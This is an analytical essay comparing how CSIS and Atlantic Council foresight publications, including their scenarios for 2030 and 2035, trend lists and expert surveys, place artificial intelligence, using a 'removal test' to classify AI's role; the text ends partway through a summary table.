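# How CSIS and the Atlantic Council place artificial intelligence in their scenarios and global-risk outlooks

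## The two institutions, their foresight publications and the roles AI can play in them

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council are think tanks in Washington, DC. CSIS describes itself as bipartisan and nonprofit, and takes no policy positions of its own. The Atlantic Council works on US relations with allies and gives its mission as "shaping the global future" alongside them. Both write largely for people in government, and both publish foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to prepare decision-makers, not to predict. Foresight takes the form of scenarios, lists of trends or risks, expert surveys, and exercises.

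Artificial intelligence (AI) appears in much of this work, but its importance varies. A foresight author can treat frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) as determining what the world of 2035 looks like, or list AI beside ageing populations and water shortages as one more development under way. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient dividing line because both institutions published scenarios before and after it.

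### Who produces foresight at CSIS

No single office at CSIS is responsible for foresight. The center's longest-running foresight product, *Seven Revolutions*, is a presentation on long-range change that dates from 1992. Two programs have run it: Strategic Futures, which CSIS now marks as inactive, and the Risk and Foresight Group, whose remit runs from near-term geopolitical risk to the world of 2050 and beyond. Samuel Brannen directed the group and led its best-documented scenario work, published in September 2020. The group's listed output ends a year later.

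CSIS's Futures Lab applies statistical forecasting, wargames and scenario models to questions of conflict and competition, and it runs large language models on Scale AI's Donovan platform. The lab is still active, with new work as recent as November 2026. It lists its supporters as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the UN's International Organization for Migration, the United States Agency for International Development, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Meta, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Gray Space Strategies and Scale AI.

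Foresight is a sideline for CSIS's Brzezinski Chair in Global Security and Geostrategy. The chair published a set of scenarios for 2035 in May 2025, but Jon Alterman and his colleagues there spent most of 2026 on the Iran war.

A fourth unit, the Hess Center for New Frontiers, sells briefings and workshops on long-term trends. When CSIS (2023) announced the center in May of that year, it named five forces for the center to follow: demographics, water and food, energy and climate, technology and economic competitiveness, and world order. AI is not listed separately, but six weeks earlier CSIS (2023) had launched a research center for it, the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with $5 million from a CSIS trustee.

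### Who produces foresight at the Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council houses its foresight work in a single center, the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. For about a decade, the Council's Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative did this work under Mathew Burrows, who had earlier led *Global Trends*, the long-range outlook of the US National Intelligence Council. Burrows published a long-range risk outlook for the Council, *Global risks 2035*, in 2016. The center's GeoStrategy Initiative now produces the main publication, an annual series called Global Foresight.

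The Atlantic Council's AI specialists work in a different unit from its foresight team. In May 2024 the Council grouped five existing and new operations, including the GeoTech Center and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, into the Atlantic Council Technology Programs (Atlantic Council 2024). The announcement named the Scowcroft Center as a partner on defense technology but did not mention foresight. But the latest edition of Global Foresight, published since then, includes conversations with the Council's technology experts about the future of AI.

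The contents of the series change from year to year, which affects comparisons over time. The first edition, the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2022*, had ten trends, three alternative worlds, twelve risks and opportunities, and six "snow leopards", the Council's name for little-noticed developments that could have large effects. *Global Foresight 2023* added a survey and dropped the alternative worlds. *Global Foresight 2025* included written scenarios again, but the next year's edition did not.

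### Edition titles and survey years

The Atlantic Council surveys its experts before the year in each edition's title. It questioned respondents for the 2023 edition in the autumn of 2022. The next group answered in November 2023, and *The Global Foresight 2024 survey* (2024) published their replies two months later. Respondents for *Welcome to 2035* (2025) answered in late 2024, after the US presidential election. That title uses a later year because the Council names its articles on the results after the year the forecasts reach, ten years ahead.

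The Council extended this habit to the series itself with the fifth edition. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) came out one year after *Global Foresight 2025*, although their titles are eleven years apart. The survey for the 2036 edition went out in November and December 2025. Naming the four surveys by the year of their fieldwork avoids confusion: 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2022 survey is hard to place in a comparison of views before and after ChatGPT's release, because the Council dates the survey only to the fall, when ChatGPT also came out.

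The table groups the main publications by type. The last row lists a test of AI models on foreign policy questions, which CSIS includes in the Futures Lab's July 2025 work.

| Kind | Publication | Date | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Four scenarios for 2025–2030 | September 2020 | CSIS, Risk and Foresight Group |
| Scenarios | Three worlds in 2030 | Winter 2021–22 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
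| Scenarios | Three worlds in 2035 | February 2025 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
| Scenarios | Scenarios That Could Define 2035 | May 2025 | CSIS, Brzezinski Chair |
| Trend lists | Seven Revolutions | Since 1992 | CSIS, successive programs |
| Trend lists | Ten trends behind the three worlds in 2030 | Winter 2021–22 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
| Trend lists | Five megatrends | Since May 2023 | CSIS, Hess Center |
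| Expert surveys | 2022 survey, 167 respondents (edition titled 2023) | Results January 2023 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
| Expert surveys | 2023 survey, nearly 300 respondents (edition titled 2024) | Results January 2024 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
| Expert surveys | 2024 survey, 357 respondents (edition titled 2025) | Results February 2025 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
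| Expert surveys | 2025 survey, 447 respondents (edition titled 2036) | Results February 2026 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
| Risk lists | Global Risks 2035 | September 2016 | Atlantic Council |
| Risk lists | Annual risks and opportunities | Editions titled 2022 to 2024 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
| Scans for overlooked developments | Snow leopards | From the edition titled 2022 | Atlantic Council, Scowcroft Center |
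| Tests that use AI models | AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy | July 2025 | CSIS, Futures Lab |

Each institution produced two of the four scenario sets, one before ChatGPT and one after it. This makes comparison easier, though four texts by four different teams are a small sample.

### How authors build a set of scenarios

A scenario is a narrative of one possible future, usually published as part of a contrasting set. The UK government's methods guide, *The Futures Toolkit*, describes a standard procedure for writing them. A team first lists every force for change it can think of under six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. It then charts each force by how much it matters to the question and how certain its outcome is. Important forces whose outcome is certain need action now, while those that could go either way are "critical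 uncertainties". The team picks two of these uncertainties as axes and writes a story for each of the four combinations of their endpoints.

*Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030* followed this method closely. Brannen and five colleagues reviewed the literature on geopolitical, military and technology trends. They sorted the trends into a matrix that separated high-impact trends that were very likely from those that were very uncertain. Brannen then interviewed defense and security experts, some of them inside the Pentagon, and kept revising the matrix based on what they told him. The most uncertain high-impact trends became the two scenario axes, both about the United States and China.

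US intelligence analysts had made the same distinction some years earlier. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030*, published in December 2012, defines megatrends as factors that "will likely occur under any scenario" and game-changers as critical variables with far less certain paths. On this basis, a trend is a development that is expected to continue in every scenario, so it does not distinguish one scenario from another. A driver is a force whose course determines which future comes about.

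Neither institution uses the words this strictly. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* refers to "trends and uncertainties—drivers of change", which counts both trends and uncertainties as drivers. CSIS has called the subjects of Seven Revolutions "drivers of change" in a fact sheet and "macrotrends" on its website. So when a publication calls AI a driver, readers can infer very little about AI's role from that word alone.

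Eric Palomaa, who directs the Hess Center, argues in CSIS's *Agency in an Age of Uncertainty* that long-term trends give planners fixed points to reason from. He adds that trends alone are not enough for prediction because they miss the disruptions that alter them. AI is a small part of the trend list in his essay, where he names it under the heading of technology along with biotechnology, semiconductors, supercomputing, precision agriculture and renewable energy.

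In a two-axis scenario set like Brannen's, the axes show the reader what the drivers are. Later sets make the drivers harder to identify. For CSIS's *Scenarios That Could Define 2035* (2025), the Brzezinski Chair drafted the stories and then added comments from outside and in-house experts. *Three worlds in 2035*, by Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo, describes its method as assessing how trends and uncertainties in fields from geopolitics to technology might interact. Neither introduction names a pair of axes, so the reader has to work out from the narratives what separates one future from another.

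### Four roles for AI, and the removal test

AI can play four roles in such a text. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A passing mention: the text names AI, and nothing depends on it.
2. One trend in a list: AI has an entry, or part of one, and the authors expect it to advance whatever else happens.
3. A cause of an event inside a scenario: something happens because of AI, but the story would have ended in the same place without it.
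4. A driver that separates one scenario from another: the futures differ because AI took a different course in each.

The removal test tells these roles apart by asking whether the outcome would change if we took AI out of the text and left everything else as written. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the story, usually what the scenario's title describes.

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, share a shipping strait, and an analyst writes two scenarios for 2035. In "Open Strait", the countries have renewed their navigation treaty. In "Closed Strait", the treaty has lapsed and warships turn merchant vessels away.

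In a first draft, AI appears only in a line about harbor pilots who chat with AI assistants on the night shift. This is a passing mention, because removing the line would change neither ending. A second draft opens with five trends that will shape the strait: older crews, warmer water, bigger ships, cheaper drones and wider use of AI in ports. Here AI is a trend, though removing it would still leave both endings unchanged.

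In a third draft of "Closed Strait", an AI navigation system misreads a buoy and steers a tanker into a Sudland patrol boat. Crowds gather and ambassadors go home. But the analyst has also written that the treaty ran out a month earlier in a quarrel over fishing rights, and that neither government meant to renew it. Without the AI system there would be no collision, but the strait would still close, so AI causes an event in this draft but does not change the outcome.

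The fourth draft drops the fishing quarrel. In "Open Strait" the two countries share an AI system that tracks every ship, and both trust its reports. In "Closed Strait" Norland gets the system first and uses it to find Sudland's submarines, so Sudland shuts the strait to protect them. AI is the driver, because without it nothing in the text would explain why the strait is open in one scenario and closed in the other.

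Another way to check the third draft is to replace AI with an ordinary cause. For example, a drunk helmsman could also have hit the patrol boat. If a scenario still works after such a swap, AI is an interchangeable cause in it, and readers can learn little from the scenario about what AI in particular is expected to do.

### Limits of the test

Removing AI from a scenario to test whether it is a driver can give a false positive. If AI has made both Norland and Sudland rich in every scenario, removing it changes every ending, but AI does not explain why the endings differ. In that case AI is an important trend rather than a driver. A reader therefore has to compare how AI develops across all the scenarios before calling it a driver.

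Texts can also discuss AI without naming it. Some references to automation, autonomous weapons, digital surveillance or "emerging technologies" cover AI, while others do not. This ambiguity is greatest in older texts. For example, *Welcome to 2030*, by Burrows and Agachi, discusses job losses from robotics and automation in a passage that does not mention AI. A search for the term would miss that passage, but counting every machine as AI would inflate the result. It is safest to report such passages as implied AI, separately from explicit mentions.

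The test also requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which authors seldom state. A long narrative usually gives enough reasons for its ending to support a fair judgment. But in a three-paragraph scenario, two careful readers could disagree about whether AI caused an event or decided the outcome.

It applies to what a text contains, which may differ from what its authors believe. Sponsors and assigned subjects limit what a paper covers. Brannen's scenarios, for example, were produced for the Strategic Trends Division of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and their subject was great-power competition from the start. An institution can also leave AI to its specialists, so a thin treatment of AI in a foresight paper is weak evidence of CSIS's or the Atlantic Council's overall view of it.

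Finally, the test applies only to publications that describe how events turn out. A survey can show how many questions the organizers gave to AI and how respondents rank AI against other dangers, but not that AI decides between futures. The same limit applies to risk lists, unless an entry spells out what the risk would lead to. The Futures Lab's work also requires separating AI as a subject from AI as a tool, since the lab often uses language models for its analysis. For example, a team can use AI to write or play out a crisis over Taiwan in which AI has no part.

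## Narrative scenarios and trend lists written before 2023

Four works show how the two institutions treated AI before ChatGPT: two sets of world scenarios, CSIS's long-running list of global forces, and an Atlantic Council report on the future of cyber conflict. No outcome in the world scenarios explicitly depends on AI; the closest is a future in which many people lose their jobs to automation. Only the cyber report contains futures that differ because of how AI developed.

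These works are a sample of what the institutions wrote in those years. The Atlantic Council's *What World Post-COVID-19* (2020), for example, describes three other scenarios, "Great Accelerator Downwards," "China First" and "New Renaissance."

### The four CSIS scenarios for 2025 to 2030

CSIS published *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030* on September 16, 2020. Brannen's two axes for the scenarios were the relative influence of the United States and China, and the relationship between them. In a Twitter post the next day, reproduced by Democracy Digest, he said he had interviewed 30 experts inside and outside governments.

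The article's written findings cover the four worlds together, without naming them. CSIS presented the individual storylines in charts and four videos, so an AI subplot in one of the videos would not appear in the findings. But the findings do explain why the worlds differ.

In Brannen's scenarios, most outcomes depended on the balance of influence between the United States and China. Where US influence matched or exceeded China's, the two countries could cooperate on some shared interests. Their rivalry intensified in every scenario except the one where China's global influence shrank the most. The risk of war was especially high where both countries had lost influence and the world had recovered badly from Covid-19. Iran was most aggressive when it sensed weak US commitment to the Middle East, and North Korea was more willing to negotiate when the United States was stronger and China weaker.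 Brannen thought the most likely outcome was a loose multipolarity in which countries such as India, Japan and Germany act independently.

Technology gets one paragraph, which does not mention AI. Brannen thought military applications were "more likely to be evolutionary than revolutionary." He listed hypersonic weapons, autonomous systems, and synthetic biology as three technologies to watch, in order of likely strategic importance. Autonomous systems usually rely on some form of AI, so their inclusion is an implied reference to it.

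He also called technological surprise a "black swan," a term for an extreme event that nobody can foresee in detail, although he considered some such surprise inevitable. His method required an axis to be both important and uncertain, and technological surprise was both. But an axis also needs two endpoints that a writer can describe, and an unspecified surprise has none. This may be why technology stayed outside the structure of the scenarios. Removing autonomous systems from the findings would not change the position of the United States or China in any of the four worlds.

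### The Atlantic Council's three worlds in 2030

The Atlantic Council published *Welcome to 2030* on its website in December 2021 and included it in the PDF edition of *Global Foresight 2022* in April 2022. In it, Burrows and Agachi begin with ten trends they expect to shape the decade. They name AI under two and discuss automation under two others.

| Trend | AI or automation in the entry |
|---|---|
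| 1. Covid-19 vaccines and their unequal distribution | None |
| 2. Technology's "double-edged sword" | Automation as a source of long-term job insecurity |
| 3. Deglobalization | None |
| 4. Deepening domestic disorders | Employers' investment in robotics and automation |
| 5. A new world order | None |
| 6. US-Chinese competition over climate change | None |
| 7. Middle powers' balancing act | None |
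| 8. Europe's quest for strategic autonomy | AI named: the EU is trying to set standards for it |
| 9. Hedging in the Asia-Pacific | None |
| 10. Internationalization of conflict | AI named: one of several technologies that could make the internet less secure |

The entry on European autonomy mentions AI in one sentence. The entry on conflict lists AI with biotechnology, 5G, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as technologies that might expose new weaknesses or give attackers new tools. The second entry is on technology, but most of it concerns remote work.

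The first world, "Cold War II, with a Twist," begins with American policy toward China. Washington recognizes Taiwan in 2025, Beijing seizes the Pratas Islands, and Russia and China start planning simultaneous invasions of Ukraine and Taiwan. The twist is that most European and Asian allies refuse to follow the United States, and European and Southeast Asian countries organize a peace conference instead. Technology matters a great deal in this world, mostly as an object of trade policy. The United States restricts chip exports and sets quotas on Chinese science students, and American firms move laboratories to Europe to find Chinese talent there. Burrows and Agachi explain the importance of chips by their use in climate-related products such as high-powered sensors and do not mention AI.

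In "A World Transformed by Climate Shocks," extreme weather pushes the United States and China to cooperate. In the late 2020s, heavy rain and rising seas displace more than a million people around New York, and a typhoon halts factories in China's Pearl River Delta for four months. Washington shares climate technologies with foreign manufacturers and explores geoengineering. AI is again absent from the scenario.

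Automation affects the outcome only in the third scenario, "A Democratic Renaissance." Employers rush to automate in 2021 and 2022, and low-skilled workers who had briefly won higher wages find they are expendable. In the United States, people who have dropped out of the job market fuel populism on both the left and the right. A million people march on Washington, and the National Guard fails to prevent a deadly clash with armed right-wing groups. The shock produces a fragile centrist coalition, which passes a small "New Deal" built around training programs.

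It is hard to say whether democracy would have recovered in this story without automation, because Burrows and Agachi also give other causes. The pandemic had already exposed deep divisions in Western societies, and a Chinese slowdown in the mid-2020s restores Western confidence and gives leaders room to strengthen the safety net. But job losses from automation cause the crisis in the American storyline, so removing automation would probably change that storyline's ending.

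Automation puts people out of work in the third scenario, but AI is at most implied. Offshoring or a long recession could have caused the same job losses, and nothing in the story requires machines that reason or use language. Burrows and Agachi also include advancing automation in their list of general trends, so the third scenario differs from the others in how governments respond to the job losses.

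### Seven Revolutions

CSIS's Seven Revolutions is a list of forces, without alternative endings to compare. An overview sheet from about 2019 divides them into population, resources, technology, information, economics, security and governance. Erik Peterson's 2004 article on the list has nearly the same seven headings, with a horizon of 2025 instead of 2050. The current description on the CSIS website leaves out economics.

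AI is one of five items under technology, along with robotics, 3D printing, the Internet of Things and biotechnology. CSIS expected rapid progress "in decades ahead" in applying narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and then a move to human-like general intelligence with "revolutionary and startling implications," which the entry does not specify. CSIS seems to have considered biotechnology the most significant of the five, since the same section describes the present as "the Biotechnology Century."

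AI comes up again under information, where CSIS warned that deepfakes (synthetic media made with AI) would make the problem of fake news much worse, and suggested that AI-assisted software could help teachers personalize lessons. CSIS did not mention AI under economics, security or governance. It discussed drones and missiles under security, and under economics it forecast upheaval in the job market without giving a cause.

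### AI in the Council's cybersecurity scenarios

The Atlantic Council's cybersecurity specialists gave AI more weight. *Alternate cybersecurity futures* (Watts, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) sets out three scenarios that grew out of a meeting of security experts. According to its introduction, AI combined with large data sets could "exponentially amplify information-warfare campaigns," which states were already waging without AI.

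Two of the scenarios fit that description. In J.D. Work's scenario, rivalry between great powers drives the conflict. Intruders tamper with the algorithms behind an American missile-defense system, and its interceptor misses a missile fired by Myanmar. Leaked documents reveal that German intelligence uses machine learning to choose which devices to bug, and European politicians use the leak as a pretext for protectionism. Both episodes depend on AI or similar software, but the rivalry would continue without either one.

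Nina Kollars's scenario is about social media. A video inviting people to emigrate to Russia sets off mob violence, and Kollars writes that it needed no bots because "humans did well enough on their own." China filters its internet with neural networks, which its adversaries try to mistrain. The democracies slow down anything that spreads too fast, whatever its content. AI makes the Chinese system more brittle, but governments take control of social media because they fear viral content.

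In the remaining scenario, Chris Whyte gives AI a much larger role than amplification. He argues that AI will, "arguably more than any other driving force," determine what combatants online can do. It speeds up attacks and lowers the skill they require, so more groups can carry them out. It also allows intrusion tools to adapt to a defender's countermeasures. Whyte expects defenders to benefit less from AI tools than attackers. Defenders also find it harder to work out why a system failed, and in a crisis they may treat a botched intrusion as part of a larger attack.

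Whyte then builds four worlds from two uncertainties: whether states or private companies lead AI development, and whether the internet stays global or splits along national lines.

| | Internet splits along national lines | Internet stays global |
|---|---|---|
| States lead AI development | Rival blocs run an AI arms race, and AI matters more than in any other world | States agree on standards for automated cyber operations, and deterrence partly works |
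| Companies lead AI development | Companies come under public pressure to protect their own networks and can obstruct military use of them | Vendors sell protection inside closed systems, which makes cooperation between rival states harder |

AI is a driver in this scenario because its development differs across the four worlds, and the nature of cyber conflict changes with it. The outcome is narrower than in the world scenarios, because Whyte examines how states fight online and leaves open who leads the international order.

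The Atlantic Council had a scenario with AI as a driver in 2019. Two years later, Burrows and Agachi, writing for the Council, cited it as an example under the last of their ten trends, describing it as a future in which AI leads to "an arms race and generalized insecurity."

### Results of the removal test

The table gives the result for each work.

| Work | What decides the outcome | AI in the text | Result of removing AI | Role of AI |
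|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, four scenarios for 2025–2030 | US and Chinese influence, and relations between the two | Implied: autonomous systems | No change in the written findings | Passing mention, implied only |
| *Welcome to 2030*, ten trends | No endings | Named under two trends | Test does not apply | Part of two trends |
| "Cold War II, with a Twist" | US policy on China, and allies' refusal to follow it | None | No change | None |
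| "A World Transformed by Climate Shocks" | Extreme weather | None | No change | None |
| "A Democratic Renaissance" | Western response to inequality, and China's slowdown | Implied: automation of jobs | US storyline loses its crisis, unless something else destroys the jobs | Cause of events, implied only |
| Seven Revolutions | No endings | Named under technology and information | Test does not apply | One trend in a list |
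| Cyber scenario by Work | Great-power rivalry | Named: machine learning | Some incidents disappear, but the rivalry continues | Cause of events |
| Cyber scenario by Whyte | Who leads AI development, and whether the internet splits | Named throughout | Four worlds shrink to two | Driver |
| Cyber scenario by Kollars | Governments' fear of viral content | Named: filters and attacks on them | China needs another way to filter, but the internet still splits | Cause of events |

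The entry for "A Democratic Renaissance" is the most open to dispute, because a reader who counts all workplace automation as AI could call AI a driver of the American storyline.

### What the authors expected, and events by late 2026

The world scenarios run to 2030, so some of their forecasts could still come true. But enough has happened to distinguish errors about what AI would be able to do from errors about what it would change.

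The clearest error about capabilities is the timeline for general AI. Whyte assumed in 2019 that it was "some decades away," and CSIS used a similarly long horizon. By late 2026, AI systems were writing large programs and proving theorems that had been open for decades. General AI had not arrived, but "decades" now looks much too long. The Atlantic Council's outlook has also changed. *Welcome to 2036*, by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, includes AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities among its headline possibilities for the next ten years.

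Whyte's predictions about narrower abilities were more accurate. He expected AI to let people carry out attacks that had been too difficult for them, and software that writes programs on request does lower the skill an attacker needs.

The errors about strategic effects are larger, and better forecasts of capability would not have prevented all of them. In another article in *Global Foresight 2022*, Burrows and Robert Manning wrote that AI applications would "become ubiquitous during this decade," yet Burrows's three worlds for 2030 do not mention them. CSIS likewise expected general AI to have startling implications, but its sections on security and governance did not discuss them.

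Burrows and Agachi correctly anticipated a US campaign to deny chips to China, but they missed the main reason for it. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, less than a year after *Welcome to 2030* appeared, in large part to limit Chinese progress in AI and supercomputing.

The world scenarios also give AI companies no part in strategy. Whyte did consider them when he asked who leads AI development, but none of his four worlds quite matches the mix that has emerged. Companies build the leading models, while the US government uses chip restrictions to limit who can buy the hardware to train them.

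Burrows and Agachi expected a rush to automate in 2021 and 2022 to start trouble over jobs. They thought it would mainly hurt unskilled and semiskilled workers, while "tech-savvy workers" did well at first. They did not describe software that can write and converse. Such software affects office work that earlier automation mostly did not, so the protests they imagined may draw different people.

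## Narrative scenarios for 2035

In 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, each institution published three new scenarios for 2035, the Atlantic Council in February and CSIS on May 14. AI plays a larger part in them than in the world scenarios of 2020 and 2021, but it does not clearly decide the outcome of any of the six. It comes closest to doing so in a CSIS scenario about the collapse of trust, though the author, Jon Alterman, never uses the term "AI" in it.

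In its summary, the Atlantic Council attributes its three worlds to China's rise, worsening climate change and a changing international order. AI is not on that list, so readers have to look for it in the stories.

### The smallpox plot

In "The reluctant international order," the institutions that the United States and its allies built after 1945 still work in 2035, though few governments are enthusiastic about them. Engelke and colleagues give many reasons why these institutions survive. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea never form a real military alliance. Russia comes out of the war in Ukraine too weak to start a similar war further west, and Xi Jinping decides not to risk China's future over Taiwan. Trade keeps growing despite the tariff wars of the 2020s, partly because multinational companies voice their support for it.

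AI enters near the end of the story. In 2029 a doomsday cult uses an "AI-enhanced" form of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms through their DNA, to develop a deadlier, more contagious strain of smallpox. National intelligence services and INTERPOL stop the cult just before it releases the virus. Most governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, are horrified and help create an agency to deal with the combination of AI and biology. The agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but big technology firms and scientific organizations join it as formal members alongside governments.

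### What AI adds to the plot

The outcome in this scenario is an international order that has neither collapsed nor recovered. If we apply the removal test by taking AI out of the plot and leaving the rest as written, the cult still has synthetic biology, a virus and the wish to use it. Whether it could still make its new strain depends on how much of the work AI did, which Engelke and colleagues do not explain beyond calling the process "AI-enhanced".

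The references suggest that the scenario might have worked with biology alone, without AI. In the footnoted edition, the Atlantic Council supports the passage with a 2018 article in *Nature* about smallpox, a 2020 article on engineered pathogens from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, and a 2021 article of its own. The only reference with AI in its title is a Johns Hopkins web page, "AIxBIO." The note on the new agency leads to an article about Gulf trade and diplomacy, apparently by mistake.

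*Facing the future of bioterrorism* (Pavel and Venkatram, 2021), published by the Council, is the most useful of these for the test because it describes nearly the same danger without mentioning AI. Barry Pavel, who directed the Scowcroft Center at the time, and Vikram Venkatram argue that biological tools were becoming cheaper and easier to use, which would let terrorists make pathogens from genetic data or modify existing ones. One of their examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Engelke and colleagues also use as their model. In the 1990s the cult tried to engineer anthrax that people could inhale. It failed for lack of expertise, even though its members included former biologists, and instead released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Pavel and Venkatram also discuss a published method for synthesizing horsepox, a virus very similar to smallpox. They expected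 the remaining barriers to keep falling over the following decade, which includes 2029.

AI's most plausible contribution is therefore expertise. Aum Shinrikyo had trained people and still failed, so a system that could guide a cult through the difficult steps might turn a failed plot into a near miss. AI might also help with design, since making a virus both deadlier and more contagious is probably harder than copying a known one. Both are reasonable readings of the passage, but it doesn't state either. Even a cult with ordinary smallpox would probably have frightened governments into acting.

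The response to the plot also works without AI. Pavel and Venkatram recommended that the United States cooperate with other countries to watch for new pathogens, restrict access to the most dangerous ones and build global response networks. They wanted to include adversaries, because an attack that began in China or Russia would still reach the United States and its allies. But without AI, the agency would be a biosecurity body, and governments would have less reason to give technology firms a seat.

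Finally, if we removed the whole plot, Russia would still be weak, China would still be cautious and most governments would still want trade. The order would lose one new institution and some goodwill. Engelke and colleagues present the scare as the most vivid demonstration of why countries cooperate, but only after explaining why the order survived. AI is thus a cause of an event within this scenario. Cheaper laboratory tools could largely replace it as that cause, although they would not explain the technology firms' membership.

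A successful attack would have produced a very different 2035, perhaps with hundreds of millions dead. The outcome would depend on whether the intelligence services caught the cult in time, and AI would have increased the danger in either case.

### "Climate of fear" and "China ascendant"

AI matters in "Climate of fear" because it uses electricity. In this world, climate change has displaced an estimated 150 million people, and governments almost everywhere have built border walls. Greenhouse gas emissions peaked in the late 2020s, too late to keep warming below 1.5 degrees Celsius. One reason is that energy demand keeps growing faster than renewable supply, and AI's data centers add to that demand. Technology companies have made their models greener, but people use AI so widely that its total consumption is still huge. As a result, some companies have moved into nuclear energy.

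Engelke and colleagues list AI among "many drivers" of energy demand but give no figure for its share. Without AI data centers, the world in the scenario would still have its coal plants and growing demand from other sources. The pressure on energy supplies would ease somewhat, but the ending would probably stay the same. India also uses autonomous drones to police its borders with Bangladesh and Myanmar, which implies the use of AI but doesn't affect the outcome.

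The 2035 scenario is a small change from the Council's earlier climate scenario, for 2030, which did not mention AI. Both include a typhoon in China's Pearl River Delta. The 2035 scenario describes AI as ubiquitous but gives it almost no role except consuming power. It mentions no effect of AI on jobs, scientific research or the search for ways to slow the warming.

The full text of "China ascendant" does not contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence," and it does not mention semiconductors. In this scenario, China has become the most influential country in the world, mainly because the United States has turned inward. American leaders are preoccupied with a weakening economy and bitter domestic politics, while Xi finds a way to reward entrepreneurs without loosening the Communist Party's control. In 2030, after years of sabotage, propaganda and cyber operations, Taiwan's government accepts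 a settlement with Beijing without a shot being fired.

A few passages could involve AI. Engelke and colleagues credit China with technological strength and an innovative economy, and Chinese appointees gain positions in technical standards bodies. China also runs a global surveillance operation that can track ordinary people's communications, which would probably require AI to sort through the material. AI is at most implied in these passages, and removing it from the scenario would not put the United States back in the lead.

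The omission of AI is more surprising here than in a story about climate, because US chip restrictions had already made AI part of the rivalry with China. The scenario has China overtaking the United States in technology, which raises the question of which country has the better AI systems, but it attributes the whole shift to politics, trade and economic management.

### The three CSIS scenarios

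The CSIS scenarios, by contrast, are essays by Alterman about what could happen, written from the standpoint of 2025 and without dated fictional events. The 29 short expert comments appear over the text. On the introductory page, CSIS says one purpose of scenario planning is to identify "key drivers of change" and how they affect each other. The removal test gives less certain results for these essays because they describe tendencies rather than finished endings.

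An economic and demographic slowdown drives CSIS's *China Stalls*. China's population peaked at 1.4 billion in 2021 and could fall to 639 million by 2100. By 2075, there would be one person too old or too young to work for every person of working age. Alterman adds a burst property bubble, weak productivity growth and American restrictions on technology. A poorer China would lend less abroad and have to choose more carefully among its military ambitions.

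Neither Alterman nor any of the four commentators names AI in this scenario. The closest references are to the technology restrictions and to "autonomous systems" in a list of Chinese military advances. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, asks whether Beijing will pursue "tech dominance" or spend more on households and welfare, but does not specify which technologies. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations says a slowing China could still become more formidable militarily and technologically.

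*U.S. Global Leadership Falters*, Alterman's scenario for CSIS, describes an American retreat from world affairs. Many Americans think the country has paid too much for too little, and the federal budget adds to the pressure to pull back, with planned spending of $7.3 trillion in 2025 against receipts of $5.5 trillion. In the scenario, Washington stays committed to the western Pacific but does less in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. Other governments then move closer to Russia and China or accommodate regional powers.

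AI is absent from this text too, and from all ten comments on it. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute comes closest to the subject when she doubts that, without help from its allies, the United States could impose the technology restrictions it needs to manage China. Those restrictions presumably include the ones on chips, so her argument may involve AI indirectly.

### "Trust Fails"

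Technology drives the remaining CSIS scenario, *Trust Fails*. Alterman first describes how technology has helped strangers trust each other. People buy goods from sellers they will never meet, banks move money without paper documents, and databases can confirm almost any claim about a person. He then considers how technology could undo this trust. Deepfakes and forged records could make evidence unreliable. Social media algorithms reward posts that provoke outrage, and hostile groups can use their own algorithms to generate disinformation and learn what works. If trust collapsed, trade would slow, politics would become more polarized, and poorer countries would find it harder to attract investment.

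Alterman describes all this without using the term "AI." He attributes deepfakes to "advanced technology" and false records to "computing power." Three of the commentators' eleven comments do name AI, and they are the only three in the whole set that do.

In one comment, Greg Allen, who directs CSIS's AI center, notes that technical tools can still usually detect AI alterations in a recording, but that this is getting harder every day. He therefore expects a recording's existence to matter much less than an auditable history of who has handled it. In another comment, he says this change is so important because, until now, it has been much easier to produce good evidence of an event than a good forgery.

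The other two are by Christopher Byrd, a research fellow at RAND. Byrd suspects that middle-tier economies could have the most trouble with AI forgeries, because rich countries will have better detection tools and the poorest may rely less on contracts and written records. He also expects companies with AI expertise to build the detection tools, but foreign governments may not want American companies deciding what is fake.

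Some threats to trust in this scenario don't depend on AI. A hacker could change a few entries in a government database and cast doubt on all the others. People could still spread lies by hand, and Will Carter, another commentator, warns that quantum computers could break the encryption behind online commerce. But the scenario depends heavily on forgery becoming cheap and convincing, and AI is the main reason to expect that. Human forgers could replace AI in a single case, but hardly on the scale Alterman has in mind, so trust might weaken less without AI.

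AI therefore comes closer to determining the outcome here than in any of the other five scenarios. It is still not a clear driver, because the set has no contrasting scenario in which AI develops differently. In his other two essays, Alterman does not discuss whether people can still tell real evidence from fakes. All three of his scenarios could happen together, with China stalling, the United States retreating and trust collapsing everywhere.

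| Scenario | What decides the outcome | AI in the text | Result of removing AI | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The reluctant international order" | Weak opposition to the existing order, and the costs of not cooperating | Named: smallpox plot and new agency | Order survives, and the agency has less need of technology firms | Cause of an event |
| "Climate of fear" | Climate change and slow decarbonization | Named: energy demand. Implied: border drones | Somewhat lower energy demand, same crisis | Minor contributing cause |
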